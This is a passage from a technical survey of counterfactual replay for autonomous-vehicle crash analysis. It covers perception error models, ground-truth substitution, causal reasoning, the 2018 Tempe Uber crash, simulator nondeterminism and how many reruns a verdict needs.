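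A perception score therefore can't certify that a planner is safe, because a drive can score well on perception and still break the driving rules. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the harmful errors, collisions quickly became rarer while the perception scores stayed high. The failures are isolated cases among many harmless errors of similar size. Each one looks likely under the error model, but how often they occur is unknown because, as they acknowledge, nobody could add up the total probability. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths and didn't react, though this made little difference in the few comparisons with full simulation.

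In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) combined a search for harmful errors with a more realistic error model. Their neural network imitates a chosen camera detector, including its phantoms and duplicate detections. They used recorded nuScenes scenes to test a planner that had learned from human driving. With typical errors from the model, the planner's three-second plans led to a collision in 3.4% to 3.6% of scenes, close to the 3.2% to 3.4% with the real detectors. When they searched for harmful errors, keeping each within three standard deviations of the model's average, the collision rate rose to between 5.9% and 6.3%, an increase of up to 85%. These errors were about the same size as the detector's ordinary ones, or smaller.

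The 85% increase is small in absolute terms, at nearly three extra scenes in every hundred. The search found no collision within the allowed errors in about 94% of scenes, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

A successful search shows that the planner has a weakness, but not that the weakness caused the particular crash being investigated. The two badly timed misses and the 20 missing lists both end at 6.7 m/s, so an investigator needs the log to tell which of them happened.

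### Why size is a poor measure of harm

Li and Yang (2023) explain in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* why we can't save time by adding back only the largest recorded errors. Many planners give each possible action a utility, a number for how good its outcome would be, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. A perception error of any size affects that choice only if it changes how the actions compare.

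In their example, a vehicle 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide. A cone stands 2 to 3 m to the left of the centre line, but perception places it 0 to 1 m to the left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, stopping hard has −5, and passing safely has 0. With the true position, driving on has a utility 5 higher than stopping. With the reported position, its utility is 5 lower, so this 2 m error makes the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily. A 5 m error that placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right would not have changed the decision, because driving on would still have had a utility 5 higher than stopping.

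Li and Yang score an error by how far it lowers the planner's preference for the best action. If a* is the best action given the true objects and a is any alternative, the change is

Δξ(a) = [ U(a*) − U(a) ] with real perception − [ U(a*) − U(a) ] with true objects

where U is the expected utility. The score is the lowest value of Δξ over all alternatives. The 2 m error scores −10 and the 5 m error scores 0.

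Measuring how far the vehicle's behaviour changes isn't reliable either. A phantom cone might cause a long but harmless detour, while a real cone reported slightly out of place might shift the path by only a few centimetres and still lead the vehicle to hit it. Behaviour can also stay the same while the danger grows. In another of their examples, phantom cones on both sides leave the path unchanged, but the planner rates it as much worse.

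Distance is also a misleading guide to how serious a missed obstacle is. Li and Yang simulated a vehicle driving at 14 m/s that needed about 30 m to stop, and removed a stationary obstacle from its object list. Under two existing measures, the miss was worse the closer the obstacle was. Under the planner-based score, it was worst at 30 m, because the vehicle could just have stopped at that distance if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 m it would have crashed anyway. The worst distance would be shorter for a vehicle with stronger brakes.

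Ten human drivers judged pairs of scenarios in which the planner-based score and a measure of behaviour change ranked the two errors differently. They agreed with the planner-based score only 61% of the time. The score also depends on the planner's utilities, so if these give cyclists no extra room, labelling a cyclist as a car scores as harmless.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on each image at low and high resolution and compared the resulting driving decisions. For one braking controller, the higher resolution made the decision better or worse in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and planners, between 34% and 62% of such changes were for the worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but it wrongly placed the bus in the vehicle's path, and the controller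 braked hard. The study compared single decisions with the scene held fixed, so it doesn't show how a whole drive would have ended. Its results do suggest that engineers should find out which perception errors matter by rerunning the planner with them, rather than guessing from the detection results.

### Whose errors does the model describe?

An error model learns how the detector behaves only in the situations its training recordings contain, and those depend on who or what was driving. Suppose the recordings come from a planner that brakes gently, and an engineer uses the model to test a planner that brakes late and hard. Hard braking tips the nose of the car down, perhaps by one degree. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the software estimates distance from where an object meets the ground, a car 30 m away will appear to be about 46 m away unless the software corrects for the tilt.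 The recordings contain hardly any such errors, so the model won't produce them, and the new planner will get more accurate object lists than it would on the road.

The model's output gives no sign of this. In Piazzoni and colleagues' model, a cell with no data takes roughly the average of its neighbours. The cells also depend only on an object's position and visibility, so the same car at the same distance gets the same error statistics whether the ego vehicle is cruising or braking at full force.

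Piazzoni and colleagues say that a vehicle using such a model should behave as it would with the real perception system. Testing this for a model fitted to real recordings would require physical drives, so they suggest the easier but weaker check of whether the modelled errors are similar to the real ones in size and distribution. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles (2025)* says it is "still unclear how and to what degree" perception affects a vehicle's behaviour in closed loop.

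If the simulator can generate camera and lidar data, engineers can at least check the error model with the planner they want to test. They run that planner with the real detector, record the errors, and compare the gap lengths and the position errors during braking with those from the model. If the two differ, they can refit the model to the new drives. If they then change the planner in response, it may drive differently again, in which case they have to repeat the comparison.

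## What happens when errors and reactions build on each other over time?

A perception error can cause a later one by changing the vehicle's path. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass a parked van, and a pedestrian is standing 1 m beyond the van's front corner and half a metre in from its outer side. If the camera passes 2.5 m from the side of the van, it first sees the pedestrian from 6 m away. If perception reports a phantom cyclist on the ego vehicle's other side, the planner moves 1 m closer to the van, and the pedestrian comes into view only at 4 m. The log then shows both the phantom and the late detection it caused.

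*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) uses this feedback to diagnose faults. In the model, a robot's control inputs change its position, which changes what it perceives next. The simulated space robot turns to viewpoints chosen so that a damaged sensor, a moving scene and a poor view would each produce different readings. The method assumes only one fault is present at a time.

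The same feedback complicates ground-truth replay. Once the true object list changes a single decision, the vehicle is in a different place from then on, and the errors in the original log no longer match what it would see. It may also meet hazards that it avoided by luck the first time.

### A phantom that prevents a collision

In this example, a vehicle drives at 15 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and has no planner delay, so it brakes as soon as an obstacle appears on its object list. Other speed changes are instant, to keep the arithmetic short. A phantom object holds the vehicle at 10 m/s for the first 2 s. A pedestrian steps from behind a hedge onto a crossing 60 m from the start and is in the vehicle's lane from 3.5 to 4.3 s. The road bends after the crossing, so a stopped car 120 m from the start comes into view only when the vehicle is 40 m away from it.

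In the original run, perception misses both the pedestrian and the stopped car. The vehicle covers the first 20 m in 2 s and the remaining 40 m to the crossing in 2.7 s, so it passes the crossing at about 4.7 s, just after the pedestrian has left. It then hits the stopped car at 8.7 s.

When the planner receives true lists of the visible objects throughout, there is no phantom and the vehicle drives at 15 m/s from the start. The pedestrian appears at 3.5 s, when the vehicle is 7.5 m from the crossing. The vehicle needs 18.75 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 11.6 m/s (42 km/h).

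When the replay supplies true lists only from 2 s onward, the phantom still delays the vehicle, which is 17.5 m from the crossing at 3.5 s. The vehicle brakes and is still 7.4 m from the crossing when the pedestrian leaves the lane. It then drives on, detects the stopped car 40 m ahead and stops in time.

### Whole run, later start or short window

These reruns use the same substitute for real perception over different stretches of the drive. The table also includes two reruns that switch back to real perception after a short window.

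| True lists used | At the crossing | At the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Never | passes after the pedestrian | hits it |
| Whole run | hits the pedestrian | not reached |
| From 2 s onward | brakes, pedestrian leaves | stops |
| From 0 to 2 s only | hits the pedestrian | not reached |
| From 6 to 7 s only | passes after the pedestrian | unknown |

The last result is unknown because the vehicle slows to 9 m/s during that second and is then 28 m from the stopped car. Real perception now has to detect the car from a series of positions that did not occur in the original run. If it misses the car again, the vehicle speeds up and hits the car. The recorded misses can't be used to determine whether this happens, so the real detector must be run on the new images.

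Replacing the perception output with ground truth for the whole run tests whether ground truth throughout would have prevented the failure. Replacing it only from time t onward (a suffix) tests whether the failure was still avoidable at t, given the earlier errors. Replacing it only within a window tests whether correcting the errors in that stretch would have been enough to prevent the failure, with the vehicle's own perception before and after.

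The whole-run result is the relevant one for deciding whether to buy a better detector, but it should come from many scenarios, because a phantom detection can help in a single scenario by causing a lucky delay. The suffix is more useful for investigating why the vehicle hit the stopped car.

A formal definition of causality also supports preferring the smaller change. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) defines causes for a recorded run of a system that keeps reacting to inputs. Roughly, a pattern of inputs caused the effect if the effect is absent from the most similar runs that lack the pattern. Similarity depends only on the inputs, however much the outputs differ. In the paper's example, an input x is on at every step and an output e eventually appears. The cause is "x was on at least once" rather than "x was always on", because e still appears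 if x is switched off for a single step.

They also point out that if the effect is absent from one run, its occurrence in a run less similar to the original doesn't count against a cause. If the object lists are the inputs, correcting them from 2 s onward changes fewer inputs than correcting them all, and it avoids every collision. So the crash that occurs when all the lists are corrected doesn't rule out perception as a cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues work with finite-state models, and their algorithm couldn't handle a whole car simulator, but their ordering of runs by similarity is easy to reuse.

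A suffix or window replacement is harder to set up than a whole-run replacement because it starts in the middle of a drive. Nishiyama and colleagues rewound only by the vehicle's minimum reaction time, because restarting earlier could change the planner's whole trajectory. Their simulator could resume from the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings, but full driving software also has data in memory, including its tracks and last plan. Engineers must either save that memory along with the simulator state or rerun from the beginning and switch at t. Object identities must also carry over at the switch. Otherwise, a planner that waits one second for each new track will lose 15 m of braking distance because of the switch.

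### The same hazard, or another one

The vehicle collided in both the original run and the whole-run replacement, with a pedestrian in one and a stopped car in the other. An automated check that records only "collision" would give both runs the same result, and an engineer would conclude that the violation persists with perfect perception. "The violation persists" should mean that the same hazard persists, so the log should record what the vehicle hit, where and when, as well as the score.

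Even saying that the stopped-car collision disappeared would be misleading. The vehicle never reached the stopped car, so the whole-run rerun contains no evidence about how it would have handled it. This outcome needs its own label, "not reached", alongside "avoided" and "repeated". The label also covers reruns in which the vehicle waits behind a bus until the simulation times out, which a simple script would count as a success. To test how the vehicle handles the stopped car, the engineer can start the substitution later or remove the pedestrian from the scenario, but should still report the pedestrian collision as a separate failure.

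The tool by Wan and colleagues would go wrong at its first step, which rules planning in or out as the cause. Unless its prediction substitute included the hidden pedestrian in advance, the tool would attribute the failure to the planner, even though the planner braked as hard as it could as soon as the pedestrian appeared.

The search for a message has a related problem. In this example, the outcome depends on when the true lists start:

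- before about 0.5 s, the vehicle hits the pedestrian
- from 0.5 to 7.4 s, it avoids both
- after 7.4 s, it hits the stopped car

So starting earlier can make the result worse. Binary search relies on this never happening. It always finds a point where success turns into failure, but there may be several. Suppose that in another scenario using true lists from the start prevents the crash, starting them between 2 and 5 s leads to a new collision, starting between 5 and 7.4 s works again, and starting any later fails. The search first tries the middle, at about 4.3 s, which fails. It then discards all later times and reports the message at 2 s, although true lists starting as late as 7.4 s would still have prevented the crash.

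A coarse scan avoids most of this. Trying a start every half second takes 18 reruns for the phantom example, or 18 to 36 minutes at one to two minutes each. Binary search can then narrow down when the last change from success to failure occurs. The scan can still miss a bad stretch shorter than half a second.

### Clock, position and other traffic

After a substitution, the engineer often needs to match a moment in one run to the same moment in the other, for instance to end a window or compare object lists. In the original run, the vehicle is at 42.5 m when the pedestrian appears at 3.5 s. In the whole-run replacement, it passes 42.5 m at 2.8 s, while the pedestrian is still hidden, and reaches 52.5 m by 3.5 s. Matching by clock time lines up the pedestrian but leaves the vehicle's positions 10 m apart, while matching by position lines up the view of the road and parked cars but puts the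 pedestrian in the wrong place.

Clock time is the better key for looking up recorded ground truth about scripted traffic and traffic lights, while vehicle state is better for anything fixed to the road. When a scene contains both, no recorded list fits the new run, and the simulator has to compute a new one. The two runs are easier to match at the start of a window, when they differ only in what the simulator fails to repeat, but they may be far apart by the end.

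The verdict can also depend on how the script times the pedestrian. The pedestrian above steps out at a fixed time, but many test scripts use a trigger instead, such as "step out when the vehicle is 17.5 m from the crossing". In the original run, this produces the same scene, since the vehicle is 17.5 m away at 3.5 s. With true lists throughout, however, the pedestrian steps out at 2.8 s, when the vehicle is 17.5 m away instead of 7.5 m, and the vehicle avoids both collisions. Two engineers could therefore reach opposite verdicts from scenario files that produce the same failed drive.

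A trigger keeps the encounter similar, which helps when testing how a planner handles pedestrians at crossings. With a clock, the pedestrian behaves independently of the vehicle, which is closer to what the same pedestrian would have done if they weren't watching the road. Sadeghi and colleagues note that even when traffic follows fixed paths, perception errors change the vehicle's plans and therefore its distance from everything else.

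Nishiyama and colleagues rerun the driving policies of all the other vehicles after the rewind instead of replaying their recorded movements. A car behind can then brake when the ego vehicle brakes, or run into it, and they warn that simply stopping can cause rear-end crashes. If the car behind just repeats its recorded movements, the ego vehicle's early stop might lead to a rear-end collision that any attentive driver would have avoided. With reactive traffic, however, the hazard might disappear only because another driver gave way. It's worth running both versions because, if the results differ, the verdict depends on the other drivers, and the engineer can look up which of them departed from their original path.

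### What to hold fixed

Pearl's structural causal models give a precise form to the question of what would have happened in this drive. A model of this kind has equations for how things work and separate random terms for everything the equations leave out. For a simulated drive, it might look like this:

list(t) = perception( world(t), memory(t), U_p(t) )

action(t) = planner( list(t), memory(t) )

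world(t+1) = physics( world(t), action(t), U_w(t) )

U_p covers random effects in the sensors and detector, and U_w covers those in the world, such as when a pedestrian decides to cross. Memory holds the tracks and earlier plans, and the latest list updates it. Ground-truth replay replaces the first equation with list(t) = truth( world(t) ) at the chosen times and leaves the other equations unchanged.

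Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first, abduction, infers which random values occurred in the failed drive. The second, action, changes the equation. The third, prediction, reruns the model with those values.

Skipping the abduction step can reverse the result. Suppose the pedestrian's starting time is random, between 0 and 10 s, and was 3.5 s in the failed drive. If the rerun keeps 3.5 s and uses true lists throughout, the vehicle always hits the pedestrian. If each rerun draws a new starting time, the vehicle hits the pedestrian only when they step out between about 3.3 and 4 s, or around 7% of the time. In most of the other reruns, the vehicle gets past the crossing and stops for the stopped car. Reruns with new starting times measure how well true lists work in this kind of scenario, but not what would have happened with true lists in the failed drive.

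*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record. Developers often give such a model the start of a recorded drive and a different manoeuvre, and call the resulting video a counterfactual. In one case, a red car came out of a side street later in the recording. The model was given only the earlier frames, so the red car was missing from its video of the ego vehicle accelerating. When the same simulated world was replayed with that manoeuvre, the red car still came out.

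Zhang and colleagues improved the videos by transferring what later frames showed to the new camera position, so the model filled in only the parts that the original camera never saw. The log can't be used to determine what was in those parts. The researchers limited the study to short horizons, roughly a second after the manoeuvre changes, in which surrounding traffic follows predetermined behaviour.

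Reusing the random seed is an easy way to attempt abduction in a simulator, but it often fails. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why, using examples from simulated epidemics. A program takes random numbers from one long sequence, using one number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected, the next for that person's incubation time, and the one after for person 2. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program never draws the incubation time, so person 2 gets a different number and may fall ill because an unrelated person was vaccinated.

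The same thing can easily happen by accident in a driving simulation. Suppose a perception error model draws one random number for each object in each object list, from a stream shared with the rest of the simulator. Turning the model off for two seconds shifts every later draw, so a pedestrian may step out at a different time even though the seed hasn't changed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how this makes paired runs quickly stop resembling each other after the first difference. Small changes can have large real consequences, but ordinary simulators make this look more common than it is.

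The remedy that Buffalo and colleagues recommend is to compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

U(event) = g( seed, event name )

The pedestrian's starting time then stays the same however many other numbers the program draws. Their placebo test also carries over well. It turns on the oracle substitute but has it pass on the real object list unchanged. If the drive comes out differently, something other than perception quality has changed.

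The same random number can produce different outcomes when conditions change. Suppose the detector misses a car whenever the number falls below the miss probability, and the number is 0.3. If the miss probability is 0.4 at 40 m and 0.2 at 25 m, the detector misses the car at 40 m but detects it at 25 m. A counterfactual should allow this difference, because the distance has changed even though the random number hasn't.

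Someone still has to decide which events in different runs count as the same. As with recorded errors, the number that determines whether the detector misses the stopped car could be tied to a time, such as 6.0 s, or to a viewing distance, such as 40 m. These coincide in the original run but no longer match once the vehicle has braked for a pedestrian. Buffalo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a patient has an appointment with one health worker in one run and a different one in the next. The leftover chance of infection could be tied to the appointment or to the pair of people. The researchers treat this as a modelling choice that no software can make automatically.

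A reasonable replay keeps fixed the initial positions, the weather and other people's decisions that don't depend on the ego vehicle. It also keeps sensor noise fixed where there is a clear match, such as the same object at the same distance. If the real detector is running, its output needs no random draw because it follows from the new image. Events with no counterpart in the original drive need fresh random values. For example, if nobody had to brake behind the ego vehicle in the failed drive, nothing in the log determines how quickly the driver behind would have reacted. The engineer can vary only that reaction time and report the share of reruns in which the hazard disappeared.

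### The Tempe crash, second by second

The best-documented failure of this kind happened on a real road, in the 2018 Tempe crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the crash in 2019. The Uber vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night, and the woman with the bicycle was crossing from its left. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline.

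| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's lane |
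| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The first detection was therefore 0.4 s earlier than in the summary by Wan and colleagues, and the object that lidar detected at 5.2 s was at first classified as "other", not as a vehicle.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and tracking history. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object with no tracking history.

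Errors built on each other here mainly through the software's memory. The SUV's path changed little, apart from slight braking for a planned right turn, so its view of her was much the same as it would have been with better tracking. Classifying her correctly for a short time would probably have helped little, because the next change of class would have erased the tracking history again.

At 1.5 s, the software planned to steer to the right of what it took for a static object. She was walking to the right. By 1.2 s that plan was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which it defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. (Jerk is how quickly the deceleration changes.)

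The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it worried about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Hard braking couldn't, so 0.2 s before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the steering wheel 0.02 s before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

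### Which substitutions would have prevented it?

Nobody has published a rerun of this crash with only the object list corrected, but the record includes the prediction rules, braking limits and speeds, which allow some rough answers.

The SUV needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s within its braking and jerk limits, so a correct prediction of her path 2.1 s before impact would have been early enough. Radar had first detected her 3.5 s before that point. If the planner had received her true future path from the first detection, it would almost certainly have had time to stop. But substituting her true path assumes the planner knows she will keep walking.

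It is less certain that correct perception would have prevented the crash. The software could not represent a pedestrian intending to cross away from a marked crossing. According to the NTSB, it "might" still have predicted such a path from her measured velocity if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian. A true object list would have supplied that classification, so it would probably have prevented the crash, but the NTSB's tentative statement is the only evidence for this. The effect of keeping her tracking history while leaving the wrong classes in place is even harder to judge. Even when the class briefly held steady, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

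Removing the one-second pause alone would have changed nothing, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it couldn't prevent. If it had also been programmed to brake just to reduce the impact, the jerk limit would have kept it from reaching 7 m/s² in time, because that took 1.4 s and only 1.2 s remained. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m away at that point and would have hit her at around 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The Tempe police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 m. Full braking 1.2 s before impact might therefore have narrowly prevented the crash, if the brakes had taken hold immediately.

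These estimates don't account for the fact that she was still moving. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have responded. It assumed ideal sensors and tried 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This simulation is the closest thing in the record to ground-truth replay, but it replaced Uber's perception and planner together, so it can't separate their effects. In a Thatcham Research track test with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

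Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have recognised her as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 s before the impact.

The two NTSB documents describe this simulation differently. The final report says that Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions, and that the new software prevented it. The NTSB's earlier, technical *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber simulated "the sensor data from the crash", and its account ends at the start of braking. If Uber simply played back the recorded data, the run was open-loop. It would then be good evidence for the detection and the first decision to brake, since the SUV was still on its original path, but it couldn't show what the sensors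 would have recorded once the SUV began to brake. The conclusion that the new software would have prevented the crash probably still holds. Four seconds before impact, the SUV was about 80 m away, and an average deceleration of 2.5 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance.

The simulation can't show which software change led to the early braking. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, no longer paused before emergency braking, and contained other changes that the NTSB doesn't list. The removed pause is an unlikely explanation because the new version braked early enough to avoid an emergency. Separating the effects of the tracking and pedestrian changes would have taken two more simulations, each with one of those changes turned off.

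One could also substitute an attentive operator for the distracted one. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. That holds whatever was wrong with the software, so the operator's distraction and the software's failure to predict her path can both be but-for causes of the death.

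## How many reruns does a verdict need?

The examples so far assume that a drive repeats exactly if nothing changes, but real driving software in a simulator often doesn't, and a small difference can decide the outcome. Suppose a stable track of the stationary car forms at 34.5 m in the worked case. The ego vehicle needs 33.75 m to stop, so it stops 0.75 m short of the car. If the object list that completes the track arrives a tenth of a second late, the vehicle is 1.5 m closer by then and hits the car at 3 m/s. When a delay like this causes the original crash, the crash may well disappear in the next run even if the engineer has replaced nothing.

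### Where the variation comes from

The modules of a driving system run in parallel, and message delays between them vary. Apollo's planner uses the latest message it has received from each of the other modules, so a short delay can make it plan with older predictions. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always give the same output for the same input. Their plans still differ between runs because the inputs differ.

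Neural networks add to the variation between runs because their running time depends on how busy the computer is. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) describe a small rover that steers by camera. If processing takes longer in one run, the rover photographs the track from different places and steers differently. Some networks are also random by design. Valle and colleagues tested a robot-arm controller that turns random noise into movements, so it may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next.

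The simulator can also make runs differ. CARLA and several others use game engines, which are built for speed more than repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues list several causes in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). The operating system may run parallel tasks in a different order each time, and adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Some engines also base the length of each physics step on how long the previous frame took to draw.

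Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA without any driving software, using cars and pedestrians that followed fixed routes through a junction. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times with a fixed physics step. Deviations from the average path reached 7 cm in runs without a collision and 59 cm after a collision. Before a collision, deviations stayed below 1 cm when the computer's load was at most 75%. Switching off perception changes that load, which is another reason to leave it running during a replay.

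Large deviations can be rare. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a batch of 100 reruns has a 74% chance of containing no such outlier.

### How often the outcome changes

A difference of a few centimetres can lead driving software to a different outcome. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives directly from sensor data. In one scenario, TransFuser++ met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it passed safely, hit the red car, got stuck in front of it, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

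A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) looked for flaky tests in five combinations of driving software, simulator and test type. The table gives their figure for the flakiest driving requirement, alongside results from the other two studies.

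| Study | Driving software and simulator | Scenarios with changing results |
|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Pylot, CARLA | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA's autopilot, CARLA | 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | Transfuser, CARLA | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG's driver, BeamNG, with traffic | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG's driver, BeamNG, empty road | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | TransFuser++, CARLA | 31% |
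| Osikowicz and colleagues | simple neural network, MetaDrive | 0% |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo, scenarios that had crashed once | 28% |

All three teams ran each scenario ten times, but their criteria differ. Osikowicz and colleagues count any change in the number of traffic violations, while Huai and colleagues count only whether the collision recurs. Runs in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, repeated exactly, down to the path of every vehicle.

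Engineers can't dismiss most of this variation as glitches. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests. In 28 of them, the driving was plausible but differed between runs, such as hitting another car in some runs and missing it in others. In 11, cars became unstable, for instance spinning on the spot, and in one, the streets vanished from under the car.

Sometimes the score varies between reruns even though the car does the same thing. In the flakiest scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision sensor recorded between zero and five collisions.

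### The failures a falsifier keeps

A falsifier that runs each scenario once and keeps the crashes will also keep some unlucky runs of scenarios that are usually safe. Suppose it tries 100 scenarios that crash in 90% of runs and 2,000 that crash in 5%. It records about 90 crashes from the first group and 100 from the second. If an engineer reruns all 190 with nothing changed, about 81 from the first group and 5 from the second crash again, and the other 104 do not. If the engineer had supplied true object lists for the rerun and they had no effect, those 104 crashes, more than half the total, would still have looked like perception failures.

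The effect is smaller in real data, but large enough to matter. Huai and colleagues collected 658 collisions that eight scenario generators had found in Apollo, and reran each scenario nine times unchanged. In each round of reruns, 60 to 94 of the collisions (9% to 14%) didn't recur. Only 471 recurred in all nine rounds.

For Pylot, the share of unreliable failures seems much higher. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests once each, 19 broke the requirement to keep clear of other cars. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, 66 broke it. They also report that 64 tests gave mixed results for this requirement. If both counts come from the same tests, as matching totals for other setups suggest, only two of the 66 failed every time.

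*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a generator may even evolve flaky tests if it evaluates each one on only a single simulator. One response is to discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a dataset whose creators removed the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. That makes sense for training a test-selection tool, but it would discard the rare crash that an engineer is trying to investigate.

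The alternative is control reruns, which repeat the failed scenario with nothing replaced and show how often the crash recurs. The original crash shouldn't count towards this rate, because the falsifier selected it for being a crash. If two of five control reruns crash, the estimate is 40%, and adding the original would raise it to 50%.

### What crash rates imply about one crash

Suppose the unchanged system crashes in 60% of control reruns, and the system with true perception crashes in 20%. True perception makes this scenario safer, but the engineer is investigating one recorded crash and wants to know whether true perception would have prevented it.

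Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a given cause, given that both did happen. Here the cause is the real perception output, as opposed to the true object list. Let p be the crash rate with real perception and q the rate with true perception. If q is no higher than p, then

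(p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and the upper bound is 0.6/0.6 = 1.

To see why there is a range, suppose the noise in a run (all its timings and random numbers) has 100 equally likely patterns. The car crashes in 60 of them with real perception and in 20 with true perception. If those 20 are all among the 60, true perception prevents 40 of the 60 crashes, or 67%. If the 20 are all among the other 40 patterns, it prevents all 60 crashes but causes 20 new ones. Separate sets of reruns would give crash rates of 60% and 20% in either case, so they can't distinguish between the two.

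This means there is at least a two-in-three chance that the recorded crash would not have happened with true perception, assuming it is a typical crash for this scenario. The probability could be different if the log shows something unusual, such as a much later detection than in the control crashes.

The probability would be exactly 0.67 if true perception never caused a crash that real perception would have avoided, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The assumption is unsafe here because perception errors can prevent crashes, as when the phantom object delayed the vehicle long enough to miss a pedestrian. The lower bound doesn't depend on monotonicity.

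The bounds require the choice between real and true perception to be independent of the noise. Running the controls on a busy computer during the day and the replays on an idle one overnight breaks this condition. Alternating the two kinds of run, or choosing between them at random, avoids the problem.

True perception can make a scenario much safer and still be unlikely to have prevented the recorded crash. If it lowers the crash rate from 90% to 60%, the probability that it would have prevented that crash, called the probability of necessity, is between 0.33 and 0.44.

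### Ten reruns or a hundred

The bounds above assume the crash rates are known, but an engineer has to estimate them. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for observed rates of exactly 60% and 20%. The intervals for the crash rates use Wilson's method, and those in the last column use a standard approximation for the ratio of two rates.

| Reruns of each kind | Crash rate, unchanged | Crash rate, true perception | Lower bound on PN |
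|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 6% to 51% | 0 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 13% to 29% | 0.49 to 0.78 |

With ten reruns of each kind, a difference of six crashes to two could easily be chance. With 100 of each at the same crash rates, the engineer can say with reasonable confidence that true perception would probably have prevented the crash. At one to two minutes per run, 200 runs take between three and seven hours.

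Clear-cut cases need far fewer reruns. If all ten control reruns crash and none of the ten with true perception do, the intervals are 72% to 100% and 0% to 28%. Taking the least favourable end of each interval gives a lower bound of about 0.6. Ten of each is therefore a sensible start. If the results are mixed, the next step is a larger batch whose size is fixed in advance, because adding runs one at a time until the answer looks convincing would make a false verdict more likely.

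Osikowicz and colleagues also recommend checking a simulator before the main experiments by running at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each. At five minutes per run, this minimum takes 25 hours. If ten runs of a scenario show seven different behaviours, they advise increasing the number of runs to at least 14.

Noise affects automated searches more because each step relies on the one before. The tool by Wan and colleagues needs about ten reruns to find one message among 1,000. If each rerun has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Repeating every step ten times would lengthen a search from about 15 minutes to two and a half hours.

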